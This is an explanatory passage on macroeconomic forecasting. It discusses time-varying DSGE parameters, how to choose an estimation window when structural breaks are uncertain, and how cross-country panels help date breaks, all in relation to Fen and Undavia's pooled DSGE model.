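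The parameters of structural models can also change over time. *Estimating Time-Varying DSGE Models Using Minimum Distance Methods* (Giraitis, Kapetanios and colleagues, 2015) found substantial changes in many parameters using the original Smets–Wouters data. *A Bayesian Local Likelihood Method for Modelling Parameter Time Variation* (Galvão, Giraitis and colleagues, 2015) let the parameters of the Smets–Wouters model change over time, which considerably improved its estimates of forecast uncertainty. *A time varying parameter structural model of the UK economy* (Petrova, Kapetanios and colleagues, 2017) reports significant gains in accuracy for most variables and horizons. These models adapt to a changing economy without foreign data, so they would be a demanding benchmark for Fen and Undavia's pooled DSGE model.

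None of this shows that 1995 was the right cutoff. *Policymaking in periods of structural changes and structural breaks* suggests that there was relatively little instability between the mid-1990s and 2020. If so, the post-1995 panel came almost entirely from one stable period and should have forecast well. Its weak results are then harder to reconcile with Fen and Undavia's explanation. However, Rossi writes that relations among economic variables changed abruptly in the Great Recession, near the start of Fen and Undavia's test period.

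Pesaran and Timmermann suggest two ways to choose a window when the date and size of a break are uncertain. One is to pick the window with the lowest error on recent data, which works best for large, clear breaks. The other is to average the forecasts from several windows, which is likely to work better for small breaks. Picking a single window carries the same risk of overfitting as picking a pool of countries. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* found that no single method was consistently best when breaks were present, and that simple regressions on a moving window often did well.

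A panel can also help a forecaster decide which years to use, even if the coefficients come only from the target country's data. If a break hits many countries at once, the panel can make its date clear even when it is hard to see in any one series. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes Jushan Bai's result that, for breaks in average levels, the estimated date becomes exact as the number of countries grows, even if only one observation lies on one side of the break. The result holds even if the countries have different averages and break sizes, and some have no break.

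A forecaster could use Bolhuis and Rayner's ranking method to test Fen and Undavia's explanation. They could treat the US before 1985 as a separate country, train one model on those data and another on recent French data of the same length, and compare how well each predicts recent US growth. Repeating this for other countries and periods would show whether distance in time usually matters more than national borders.
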